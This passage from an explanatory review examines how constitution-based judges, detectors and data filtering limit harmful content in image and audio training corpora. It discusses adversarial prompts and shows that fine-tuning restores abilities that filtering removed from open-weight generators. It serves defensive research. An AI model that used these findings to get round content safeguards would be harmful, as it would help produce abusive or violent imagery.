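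CLUE then splits each rule into conditions that must all hold. A rule against fatal injuries becomes three conditions: a person or animal is visible, the body has visible, bloody injuries, and the injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. Before the vision-language model checks the conditions, CLIP compares the image with every rule and drops the rules that seem irrelevant. At the default setting, this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images broke.

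For each remaining condition *c*, CLUE asks whether image *x* meets it and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s(x, c) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The obvious approach is to accept the condition if the score is above 0.5. This works badly because the models have habits that don't depend on the picture. One model gave low scores to "injuries indicate imminent death" for many images that did show such injuries, apparently because the description itself seemed improbable. CLUE therefore asks the same question with the image removed, which gives a baseline score s₀, and looks at how far the image moves the score:

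accept if s − s₀ > 0.8 × (1 − s₀)

reject if s − s₀ < −0.3 × s₀

Suppose the baseline is 0.1. CLUE then accepts the condition if the score with the image is above 0.82 and rejects it if the score is below 0.07. An image with a score of 0.4 would fail the simple 0.5 test, but CLUE leaves it undecided and goes on to slower checks.

One of these checks deals with misleading surroundings. Blood on the ground, for example, led one model to answer wrongly that an animal's throat had been slit. CLUE can use an object detector to find the part of the picture that the condition is about, remove it and ask again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the evidence was in that part, and CLUE accepts the condition as met. If the case is still unclear, the model reasons step by step before answering. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method had an overall accuracy of 87.4%. Accuracy fell to 66.6%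 without the corrected probabilities and to 82.7% without the division into conditions.

The test set contained about 700 images that broke one of 14 rules and 700 that nearly did. For example, an image of two people touching broke a rule if they were on a bed but not if they were on grass. With a 76-billion-parameter model, CLUE reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 85.5% when the same model received the whole constitution in one prompt. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 96.7% on the rule about kissing with teeth exposed, but fell from 95.0% to 87.5% on the rule about decayed bodies. Some rules were apparently clear enough already, and for those the extra steps only added chances for error.

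A 34-billion-parameter LlavaGuard model scored 61.2% on these images with its usual prompt, which is unsurprising because LlavaGuard's own policy doesn't forbid things like taking a shower. It scored 59.9% with a modified prompt, which suggests that changing the instructions did little to move this version away from the policy it had learned.

These results are weak evidence of how CLUE would perform on a web corpus, because an image generator made every test image. CLUE caught 95.9% of the unsafe images, so with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, its accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 6.3%. At those rates, if a thousand images in a million were unsafe, CLUE would catch 959 of them and wrongly flag about 63,000 safe images. The number wrongly flagged should be lower in practice, since most web photographs are not near misses, but Wang and colleagues did not test CLUE on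 real photographs. CLUE also takes 22 to 102 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a large corpus.

### One rule and three pictures

All 14 of CLUE's rules concern sex, nudity, injury or death, which are mostly visible. Many constitutions will also contain rules about how people treat each other. Consider the rule "no content that humiliates a person" and three imaginary photographs:

| Photograph | What the image shows | What it leaves open |
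|---|---|---|
| A man kneels in a square with a sign reading "I am a thief" around his neck, and a crowd laughs | A person being humiliated | Whether the picture is mockery, a news report or a scene from a film |
| A boy has cake all over his face, and other teenagers laugh and film him | Cake, laughter and phones | Whether he is enjoying his birthday or being bullied |
| A woman sleeps on a train with her mouth open | A sleeping passenger | Whether a friend shared it fondly or a stranger posted it to ridicule her |

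The rule, rewritten in CLUE's manner, might forbid any image in which a person wears an insulting sign, or has food or dirt on their face, while others laugh. A good judge could apply this almost perfectly, removing the first two photographs and keeping the third, whatever the story behind them. The filter would have excellent accuracy on the rewritten rule, but it would remove harmless birthday pictures and keep the mockery of the sleeping woman.

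LlavaGuard's policy handles the same photographs differently. Although it has a category called "Hate, Humiliation, Harassment", the prohibitions there concern characteristics such as race, religion, gender and disability, so read literally they don't cover the man with the sign. They would if the sign insulted his religion, unless the picture fell under the exceptions for education and historical events, and the judge usually can't tell from the picture alone whether it does. Captioning makes the problem harder to notice. If a captioner produces "a boy with cake on his face at a party", the caption presents the party as fact, and the text filter can't check it.

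As with memes, a caption may reveal a motive that the picture doesn't show. "Look at this pig" under the picture of the sleeping woman would be good evidence of intent to humiliate. Often nobody wrote the motive down, so no judge can recover it.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the filter. An image generator trained on the sleeping woman with a neutral caption gets no information about why someone posted her picture, so the poster's motive can't teach it to be cruel. Judging only what is in the training example may therefore be enough to limit what a model learns, but it doesn't protect the woman, because the objection is that a developer is using a picture someone took or shared without her consent. A constitution that covers both purposes would do better with two rules, one about what the picture and caption express and one about where the picture came from.

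### Training a small classifier from the rules

Because large judges are expensive to run, a small classifier is the natural alternative. The developer collects images that follow each rule and images that break it, labels them according to the constitution and trains the classifier to predict the labels. The classifier then scores the whole corpus without using the text of the rules, so if the constitution changes, the developer has to relabel the examples and retrain it. The classifier may also learn something other than the rule, such as that pictures with a lot of red are violent.

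For text, a language model can read the constitution and write as many example documents as the developer wants, including harmless ones that come close to breaking a rule. Chen and colleagues used Claude for their labelled test documents. Synthetic text can be dangerous, since a convincing fake weapons protocol may turn out to work. Images add several further problems.

The most serious problem is legal. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, even computer-generated ones, so a developer can't just generate examples to train a detector. Other images may be legal but still harmful to make, such as sexual pictures that resemble a real person. Someone also has to review the images. Xu and colleagues did all the annotation for SafeVision themselves, in paced sessions to limit the psychological effect, and are considering whether to withhold the most sensitive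 categories of their training data.

The method is also somewhat circular, because the developer needs an image generator that can produce harmful examples, and the filter may be meant to prevent such generators.

Even when the images are legal and the generator is capable, the labels may be wrong. In the ShieldCLIP dataset described earlier, more than a third of the unsafe captions belonged to pictures that the image classifiers labelled safe. Wang and colleagues had to discard generated pictures that didn't match their prompts. If the harmful examples are synthetic and the harmless ones are real, a classifier can also score well by detecting the generator's style. Wang and colleagues avoided this by generating both kinds.

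The alternative is to label pictures that already exist. For VisionHarm-T, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on unsafe pictures they had collected by hand, used it to search LAION-400M for more, and had the four vision-language models confirm the results. CLUE could provide labels in the same way, and Wang and colleagues suggest using them to train a smaller model, though they did not try it. Using existing pictures avoids making new harmful ones, but the developer still has to find and keep harmful pictures, and needs some examples to start the search. Requiring several judges to agree makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the borderline pictures from which the classifier could have learned where the rule stops applying.

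Small vision-language judges may make a separate classifier less necessary. The smallest LlavaGuard model has half a billion parameters, takes 0.075 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and has a balanced accuracy of 88.7% on its own test set. It still receives the policy with each image, so the developer can edit the rules without retraining. SafeVision's smaller version had trouble with new categories, which is a reason to test such a model carefully before relying on it to follow edited rules.

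### Fixed labels in practice

MONET is a recent example of filtering without a constitution. For images from its largest source, LAION-2B, Aubin and colleagues first kept only those that also appear in Re-LAION, a later release revised for safety. This removed 1.29 million images. They then ran three "not safe for work" detectors, two public and one their own, on the rest and removed any image that at least one flagged. This removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million for later stages, which dealt with duplicates, watermarks and similar problems.

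Removing an image when any one detector flags it catches more harmful images but also removes more harmless ones. Suppose three detectors make independent errors, and each catches 80% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. All three miss a harmful image 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so together they catch 99.2%. They also wrongly flag about 3% of harmless images (1 − 0.99³). Real detectors tend to make some of the same errors, so the gain in detection will be smaller. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that they lost some safe images this way.

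Combining detectors doesn't help with a kind of harm that none of them was built to find. One of MONET's public detectors, from Falconsai, had a balanced accuracy of 50.4% in the LlavaGuard comparison, about the same as guessing. Helff and colleagues explain that such detectors look for nudity and pornography and classify violence or cruelty to animals as safe. The detector was built for a narrower job than the comparison tested, but a reader who learns that MONET passed a safety filter may assume that the filter covered much more.

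Aubin and colleagues also checked for harmful images remaining in the dataset. They took a small set of sexual or otherwise unsafe images, looked through the 100 pictures in the dataset most similar to them, and found nothing harmful. This is reassuring only about pictures that resemble the starting set, and a photograph of a public humiliation probably wouldn't resemble it.

Detectors with fixed labels are fast, and anyone with the same detectors and thresholds can repeat the filtering. But people can't read the rule and argue with it. Whoever labelled the training images decided what "not safe for work" means, and a developer who disagrees about classical nudes or breastfeeding can only move a threshold or find another detector. One compromise would be to let detectors flag images broadly and have a vision-language judge apply a constitution to the flagged ones, much as O'Brien and colleagues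 used a word list before their text classifier. The judge could keep harmless pictures in the dataset with modest extra compute, but it couldn't catch harmful ones that every detector had missed.

### From good labels to a safer model

All the accuracy figures for LlavaGuard, SafeVision and CLUE measure how often a judge's label matches a reference label. None of the three teams trained an image model on the pictures their judge had approved, so their results don't show how this filtering would affect a trained model.

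In Chen and colleagues' text experiment, adding the judge that labelled best did not reduce the trained model's dangerous knowledge. The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they did contain the kind of information it wanted to remove. This is a useful check for false alarms, but not for documents the filter missed. In a large image corpus, even a good filter can miss many pictures. If 1% of 100 million pictures broke the rules and a judge caught 91.4% of them, which is LlavaGuard-7B's detection rate on its own test set, about 86,000 would remain. Only training a generator on the filtered corpus would show whether that is enough for it to learn the forbidden content.

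Helff and colleagues had the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce 11,000 pictures from prompts chosen to provoke unsafe results, and LlavaGuard rated about 20% of them unsafe. They attribute this to unsafe material in the generator's training data. That explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the results with those of a generator trained on cleaned data.

Aubin and colleagues made such a comparison for a different purpose. They trained one generator on MONET and another, with the same design, on an equally large random sample of the uncurated sources. The MONET generator followed prompts better and produced more attractive pictures. The team did not report how often either generator produced harmful images. Even if they had, it would be hard to attribute any difference to the safety filter, because MONET also differs from the raw data in resolution, duplicates, captions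 and visual quality. A test of constitutional filtering would have to change only the filter. It would also need one judge to filter the training data and another to rate the generators' pictures, since a judge that missed some kind of harm in the data would probably miss it again in the output.

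## Does filtering images stop an image generator from producing what was removed?

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, came close to the test described above, in which only the filter changes. They sorted 7.94 million captioned images with LlavaGuard, which four of the five authors had worked on. It rated 1.21% of the images, about 96,000, as unsafe. The team then trained the same image generator from scratch on several versions of this corpus, which differed only in size and share of unsafe images.

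The generator had 1.2 billion parameters. It started from random noise and removed it in many small steps, guided by the text encoder's representation of the prompt. Each version of the generator trained for 100,000 training steps, with 256 images per step. The team then gave every version the same 10,000 prompts and had LlavaGuard rate the results. Of the prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, meant to provoke an unsafe picture.

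| Training images | Share unsafe | Unsafe images (rounded, with repeats) | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8 million | 5% | 400,000 | 25.5% |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 800,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Filtering the original corpus lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%, so about four fifths remained. Adding unsafe images to the training set raised the rate, but increasing their share from 5% to 9.6% changed it by less than a percentage point. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a saturating curve to these results and concluded that an uncleaned corpus already produces half of the possible effect. The curve has four adjustable parameters, and the seven training sets contain only four different shares of unsafe images,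 so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

On harmless prompts, the models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever their training data. The training data mattered only for adversarial prompts, where the rate was 18.3% for the clean corpus, 22.8% for the original corpus (1.2% unsafe images) and 28.2% for a corpus with 5% unsafe images. The team estimates that curation accounts for about 35% of the adversarial risk, but this compares the clean corpus with the 5% one. Compared with the original corpus, filtering lowered the rate by about 20%.

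Because LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and rated the outputs, the team had three other classifiers rate the same images. Filtering also lowered the share these classifiers rated unsafe, from 11.0% to 9.2% for Llama Guard 3, from 22.9% to 19.3% for ShieldGemma and from 12.0% to 9.2% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker. It is therefore fairly certain that filtering reduced unsafe outputs, but the measured rate depends heavily on the definition of "unsafe" a developer adopts.

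At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators and provided computing resources for the work. The company has an interest in some of the paper's arguments, such as the argument that rising rates of unsafe pictures from newer models don't necessarily mean weaker safeguards. A footnote also names the company as an example of transparency about safeguards. Other researchers can check the measurements because the team released its models, generated images and safety labels under a research licence.

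### Proportion and number

Two of the training sets contain about 96,000 unsafe images each. The rate was 20.6% for the set of 8 million images and 26.2% for the set of 1 million. Another set of 1 million images, with only 12,000 unsafe ones, gave nearly the same result as the 8-million-image set. The result depends on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number, at least at these sizes.

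This makes sense because each model processed 25.6 million images in total (100,000 × 256), so a model with a smaller corpus went through it more often. The share of unsafe images therefore also determined how many times the model trained on one. To separate the two, Friedrich and colleagues doubled the length of training for a model whose corpus had 0.6% unsafe images. The model trained on unsafe images twice as many times, but the rate stayed within half a point of 18.4%, whereas doubling the share to 1.2% added 1.6 points. This result supports their interpretation but comes from a single run.

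This means a filter with a given detection rate should help about as much with 8 million images as with 1 million, even though it misses eight times as many. The 86,000 images missed in the earlier example look less alarming as a share of the 100-million-image corpus, at under 0.1%. But removing the last unsafe images may matter more than removing the first. On a smaller set of 4,000 prompts, removing half of the unsafe images lowered the rate from 20.0% to 18.4%, and removing the rest lowered it to 15.6%.

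The rule did not hold for the smallest corpus. With 100,000 images, the rate was 23.5%, two percentage points higher than with a million images and the same share. The team found signs that this model's pictures were also less varied.

### Which kinds of harm respond

Nudity and violence increased most as the share of unsafe training images grew from 0% to 9.6%. Nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1% of all outputs and violence from 5.0% to 7.1%. Hate rose from 0.6% to 1.2% and self-harm from 0.2% to 0.6%, but neither increased consistently with that share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator has to learn from pictures what nudity or a wound looks like, whereas hate and humiliation depend on how people interpret a scene. In the previous section's example of the man with a sign around his neck, a generator can learn to draw the kneeling man, the sign and the laughing crowd from three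 harmless photographs.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Self-harm made up only 0.2% of the unsafe training images, or about 190 pictures, and the clean model produced 23 self-harm pictures from 10,000 prompts. With so few pictures, chance could easily hide a trend. Hate pictures about doubled and self-harm pictures grew even more, while nudity slightly less than doubled. The more contaminated 8-million-image sets also included extra pictures from each category in equal numbers, so the rare categories grew faster than the overall share.

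Rarity doesn't explain the result for weapons as well. They made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but pictures of weapons rose only from 2.9% to 3.7% of outputs. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard makes an exception for legal and safe settings, which could leave pictures of hunting rifles and museum swords in the clean corpus for the generator to learn from.

### The cost in image quality

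Filtering barely changed image quality in this experiment. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 27.9 for the original corpus and 28.1 for the filtered one. CLIPScore was 0.260 and 0.261, respectively. But the filter had removed only 1.2% of the images, so the generator still had nearly all of the original training data.

A far more drastic removal did reduce the variety of the generators' other images. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed 869 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as garbage trucks, as a stand-in for harmful content. They then trained generators on the remaining 131 classes, which were dogs and similar animals. When asked for a removed class, generators trained on all of ImageNet produced it 67% of the time in one model design and 56% in another, according to an image classifier. Those trained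 only on the remaining classes did so 2% and 0% of the time. But their pictures of dogs covered less of the variety in real photographs. The score for this fell from 0.68 to 0.57 in the first design and from 0.71 to 0.56 in the second. Realism fell in the first design and rose in the second.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose a way to keep what is useful in unsafe pictures, since a photograph of a gun can also teach a model about light and shadow. They give the generator separate weights for safe, unsafe and shared content. A language model splits each caption, so that "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" for the unsafe weights and "a dark object resting on sand" for the shared ones. After training, the developer removes the unsafe weights. On ImageNet, this almost stopped the model from producing the restricted classes, and its images of dogs were more varied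 than those of a model trained only on dogs. The method can't replace a filter for illegal images, because the developer would still have to hold them and train on them.

### Why the clean model still produces unsafe pictures

Friedrich and colleagues call the 16.6% from the clean corpus the floor. One reason for it may be that the corpus wasn't completely clean. When they ran the other three classifiers over it, 14.7% of the images were flagged by at least one. Most of those flags came from Llama Guard 3 alone, but about 80,000 images, or 1.0%, were flagged by at least two classifiers. That is nearly as large a share as LlavaGuard had removed.

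The team trained another model on only the 6.69 million images that all four classifiers accepted, and its rate was 13.6%. To rule out an effect of corpus size, they also trained two models on 769,000 images each. The rate was 13.8% for the model whose images had passed all four classifiers and 15.3% for the one whose images had passed only LlavaGuard. Images that the filter missed may therefore explain one or two percentage points of the floor, but apparently not most of it.

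Even that small gain is uncertain, because training is partly random. In an appendix, Friedrich and colleagues report results for five models trained on the clean corpus and five on the original, each tested with five sets of random starting noise. The clean models' rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so a single model's 13.6% could be due to chance. The clean models averaged 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for those trained on the original corpus.

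In this appendix, the first row and first column of each corpus's table contain the same five numbers in the same order, which independent tests would almost never produce. This may be a copying error, but it makes the reported confidence intervals less reliable. Those intervals also treat all 25 tests as independent, although they come from only five trained models. An interval based on the five models' averages is wider, from about 15.3% to 20.1% for the clean corpus. It is still below the results for the original corpus, so filtering does help if the numbers are broadly right.

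Some of the floor may come from errors by the judge, LlavaGuard. The clean model's rate was 33.5% after 25,000 training steps but fell below 16% by the end, although the training data never changed. The model is unlikely to have learned unsafe content from that data and then forgotten it, so the judge may have mistaken badly drawn bodies for injuries or nudity. The team also reports in the appendix that LlavaGuard flagged damaged images from another model. However, it flagged few of the finished models' pictures for harmless prompts, so it wasn't flagging bad drawings indiscriminately. People would need to rate a sample of the flagged pictures to show how many were false alarms.

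### Combining familiar parts

Friedrich and colleagues also attribute part of the floor to the generator itself, which may be able to make an unsafe picture from parts that are individually safe. This would be an example of compositional generation, where a model combines things in its training data to produce something absent from it. Sundara Rajan and colleagues demonstrate compositional generation with handwritten digits. They trained a model on the digits 5 to 9 in both thin and thick strokes, but on 0 to 4 only in thin ones. The model could then draw 0 to 4 in thick strokes.

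Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in small models trained on synthetic pictures. The models first memorised the training examples, then learned to produce combinations that were less and less like them. Success with a combination depended on the product of the model's success with its parts:

P(combination) ≈ P(first part) × P(second part)

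Suppose a generator draws a recognisable otter 90% of the time and a recognisable top hat 80% of the time. Multiplying the two rates, it should draw an otter in a top hat about 72% of the time, even if its training data contains no such picture. If it can't draw otters at all, the predicted rate is zero. The formula also explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. When two parts each improve from 30% to 90%, the combination improves from 9% to 81%.

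An image generator needs training on combinations of features to produce new combinations well. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on simple shapes and varied both the number of combinations, such as a colour with a shape, and the number of examples of each. Models trained on many combinations with few examples of each did better on new combinations than models trained on few combinations with many examples of each. The large, varied datasets behind commercial generators contain a great many combinations, so they should be good training for producing new ones.

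Sethi and colleagues also found that their models were poor at going beyond the range of values in the training data. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels drew other sizes within that range well, but above it succeeded reliably only up to about 24 pixels. A filter should therefore work better if it removes a whole region of related content than if it removes only a particular combination. However, the experiments used tiny pictures of geometric shapes, and generators trained on the web start with far more material. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that much of what appears new for large models is closer to an unseen combination than to an entirely unseen concept.

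Compositional generation fits the other results fairly well. A corpus can pass LlavaGuard and still contain swimwear, red paint and hunting rifles, which an adversarial prompt can combine. Composition would also explain why the same prompt could succeed on one try and fail on another. When Friedrich and colleagues tried 256 of their prompts 16 times each on the clean model, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 40% did on some tries, and 2% did every time. The dog generators of Sundara Rajan and colleagues kept almost no ability to produce what was removed, perhaps because their training data contained few of the parts needed to draw a garbage truck.

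### Concepts from other components

The parts may also come from outside the filtered corpus. Friedrich and colleagues trained the generator from scratch, but used a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma, that had already been trained on other data. They did not filter that data, so the encoder could still represent what a prompt for violence means and how it relates to blood, skin and weapons.

Other components could bring in visual knowledge. The team used the training code from Photoroom's *PRX*, which supports several aids that rely on existing networks. One is an image autoencoder, which compresses pictures into a code and turns the code back into pictures. Photoroom's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* describes training a version of the same 1.2-billion-parameter model with the autoencoder from Flux. Friedrich and colleagues don't say whether they used an autoencoder. If they did,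 a network trained on a different set of pictures helped the clean model render details.

The code also supports perceptual losses, which Photoroom used in a separate training run. These compare a predicted picture with the correct one using another network's features, not only pixel by pixel. They are a less likely source of unsafe content because the correct pictures would still come from the filtered corpus. The other network can affect which details the generator learns from those pictures, but it doesn't supply new pictures.

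The training images are another possible route, because they were synthetic and came from generators trained on data the team didn't control. A harmless picture can still reflect what its generator had learned about bodies. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues used real photographs, drawing 1.5 million from MONET and removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. The floor should have fallen if synthetic images were its main source, but it rose to 23.1%, higher than the rate for the synthetic corpus with all its unsafe images left in.

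This counts against synthetic images as the main cause, but they could still have contributed. The real photographs came from a different pool, with different subjects and captions, and may have taught the model to draw people more realistically. Any of these differences could have raised the rate by more than removing the synthetic images lowered it.

The text encoder has the best evidence behind it. The team retrained the generator with two alternatives, ordinary CLIP and SafeCLIP, a forerunner of the ShieldCLIP method described earlier:

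| Text encoder | Original corpus | Clean corpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Switching from T5-Gemma to SafeCLIP lowered the rate by 7 to 8 points, about twice as much as filtering did. The 9.6% rate is lower than any of the 25 results for the clean corpus with T5-Gemma. Filtering helped by a similar amount with every encoder, so a developer can combine the two, although changing the encoder is difficult once training has begun.

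This doesn't show that the encoder supplied the unsafe visual content. With SafeCLIP, the generator may receive a milder request, so it could have all the parts of a violent picture but no instruction to combine them. The result for ordinary CLIP also fits poorly with the idea that an encoder brings in images from its own training. CLIP learned from pictures as well as text, yet its rate was slightly lower than T5-Gemma's, which is a language model.

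Friedrich and colleagues tried to find the unsafe information inside T5-Gemma. They averaged its representations of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction when generating pictures. The rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. They conclude in the abstract that the generator must be responsible. But the test only rules out that the information is stored in that one direction, and an encoder could spread it over many. The paper's conclusion section still attributes the floor to the text encoder's training.

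The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. The text encoder can pass on information about which things belong together in an unsafe picture, and the generator can draw those things after learning them from harmless images. To measure how much each contributes, a team would have to train every component, including the text encoder, on filtered data.

### Filtering out one half of a combination

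If a generator can produce harmful images by combining harmless concepts, a developer might remove one of those concepts from the training data to prevent this. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, which a generator trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content might produce even if its training data contained no abuse imagery. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping depictions of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow their recommendations.

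Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering as a defence in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They chose to filter out children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Since it is illegal to make the images they wanted to prevent, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, as a proxy.

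They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned images. The best methods of each type gave these results on a sample from CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images. Every picture in the sample contained at least one person:

| What the detector used | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

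Captions often fail to mention a child who is plainly visible, so a filter that uses only captions misses about two in five pictures of children. The combined method flagged a picture if a vision-language model detected a child or the caption matched a long list of child-related words. The word search also matched letters inside longer words, so "celebration" was a match because it contains "brat". This helps explain why the method wrongly flagged about a third of the pictures of adults.

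Creţu and colleagues used the combined method to filter CC3M and LAION-Face, a much larger collection of pictures containing faces. It removed about 27% of each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. They trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, using, as is usual, a text encoder and an autoencoder already trained on other data. People rated whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

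Filtering made the proxy harder to produce, and the children in the pictures looked several years older. But the protection was limited, because a user can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a filter cut the success rate per attempt from 60% to 20%, a user who made ten attempts would still have an 89% chance of at least one success. Creţu and colleagues therefore judge a defence by how many attempts a user needs, and for the proxy this number stayed low. A company that runs its model behind its own website can also check prompts and outputs, so the researchers recommend studying how filtering works together with such measures.

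The generator trained on LAION-Face was easier to misuse than the one trained on CC3M. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering will protect even less on billion-image datasets, where more pictures of children would remain. But a difference in the proportion of such pictures could explain the result just as well, and would fit the finding that proportion matters more than number. They estimate that about 0.6% of the filtered CC3M images still showed a child, compared with about 2% for LAION-Face. LAION-Face's focus on people could also explain the result.

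### Losses among related concepts

Removing images of children also affected pictures of other things. The LAION-Face generator became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child. CC3M has many pictures without people, and its generator still drew playgrounds well. After filtering, both generators drew older women when asked for a mother, and the LAION-Face generator more often produced pictures of women and mothers that looked like paintings.

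A detector with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems and caused others. The generator trained on LAION-Face no longer drew noticeably older mothers, but the one trained on CC3M now had trouble drawing playgrounds. Some loss of ability seems hard to avoid, since children appear in images with many ordinary things.

Little of this showed up in an overall quality score. Creţu and colleagues found a significant change in only two cases across four test sets. Friedrich and colleagues also measured image quality with averages over many subjects, so their finding of no loss doesn't rule out damage to particular concepts. They removed a much smaller part of their data, which should limit such damage, but to check for it, a developer would have to test the concepts most likely to appear alongside the removed ones.

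### When removing one half could work

According to the formula for combinations, removing one part helps greatly only if the model's ability to draw that part falls close to zero. The developers of GLIDE, an earlier image generator from OpenAI, came close to this when they removed pictures of people from its training data. Afterwards, they couldn't prompt it to draw any people. This prevents many kinds of harm at once, but few users want a generator that can't draw people.

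A narrower filter needs a clear definition of what to remove and a detector that misses very little. The remaining images must not contain similar content from which the model could reconstruct what was removed, which is difficult when categories have no sharp boundary. The loss of related harmless content also has to be acceptable. Removing images of children does not meet most of these conditions in a general-purpose generator, but it might easily meet them in a specialised one, such as a model for drawing furniture.

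Creţu and colleagues also discuss the limits of their proxy. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and the pictures in the study mostly showed clothed people with visible faces. Abuse imagery is more complex and might be harder for a generator to produce, so the study could underestimate how well filtering works. It could also overestimate this, because commercial models train on much more data and are better at combining concepts. Researchers can't legally check by running the test on actual abuse imagery.

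The proxy is also imperfect evidence of compositional generation. Thousands of pictures of children remained after filtering, and some of those children may have been wearing glasses, so a filtered generator could have learned the combination directly. The study is therefore best read as a test of filtering with current detectors, whose limits apply whether the generator combined the two concepts itself or learned the combination from the remaining pictures.

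### Fine-tuning after filtering

Developers often fine-tune a finished generator on attractive pictures to improve its style. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images that none of their four classifiers had flagged. The clean model's rate still rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model trained on the original corpus rose from 20.6% to 26.6%, so the advantage from filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

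Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the models became better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe things. They also report that fine-tuning left the ranking of the seven models unchanged, but this doesn't match their figures, in which the model trained on 100,000 images rose from the fourth-highest rate to the highest. The fine-tuning was also extreme, using each picture about 1,600 times. When the team repeated it with SafeCLIP, the generated images were so damaged that they triggered false alarms. A run one twentieth as long avoided this problem but still raised the rate by 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with SafeCLIP. The SafeCLIP model ended at 18.6% and the T5-Gemma model at 24.5%, so the safer encoder kept much of its advantage.

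This differs from the result for text, where fine-tuning on harmless articles did not restore the dangerous biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out. If a generator's unsafe pictures are combinations of things it can already draw, fine-tuning can restore them by improving how it draws those things, without teaching it anything forbidden.

Deliberate fine-tuning is a greater problem for open-weight generators. Creţu and colleagues propose that a good defence should make restoring a removed ability about as much work as training a model from scratch. Child filtering fell far short of this, since a little further training almost fully restored the ability to produce the proxy. They conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

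Better detectors wouldn't solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model's training data can't have included it. None of their prompts produced the character. After brief training on pictures of it, the model could draw Sprigatito and usually put glasses on it when asked. Pictures of most things that a filter might remove from an image generator's training data are easy to find, so developers can't count on the scarcity of material that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers down.

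## What changes for speech, music and other sound?

A recording of someone speaking contains more than their words. A listener may recognise the voice, notice an accent, hear that the speaker is angry or joking, and pick out a crying child or a song in the background. Many recordings contain no words. Developers still tend to judge audio by its words because they already have good tools for judging text.

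In the usual pipeline, a program first cuts a recording into segments, often by detecting when each person is speaking. A speech-recognition model then transcribes the segments, and a text filter decides from the transcripts which segments to remove. The constitution can be the same one used for text, as it can for captioned pictures.

### What the transcript leaves out

Some threats can be recognized from a transcript. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". A list of bad words wouldn't catch this sentence, but a language model probably would, because the threat is in its meaning. "See you tomorrow" is harder to classify because it can be a friendly goodbye or a threat, depending on the tone and on what happened earlier, and the transcript of a short clip contains neither.

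Sarcasm can also be lost in writing. *ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You are so smart, you are a genius", which looks like a compliment when written down.

The transcript may also be wrong. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that speech recognition typically gets 8% to 12% of words wrong in noisy speech. If a slur is as likely to be misheard as any other word, a filter that depends on that word will miss it about one time in ten. Speech recognition can also invent text, so a filter could remove a harmless recording because of words nobody said. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 1% of transcriptions are entirely made up.

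A recording without speech produces an empty transcript, which gives a text filter nothing to flag. Recordings of sexual moaning or of someone being beaten would therefore pass. Discarding every recording without words would solve this, but it would also remove birdsong and piano music.

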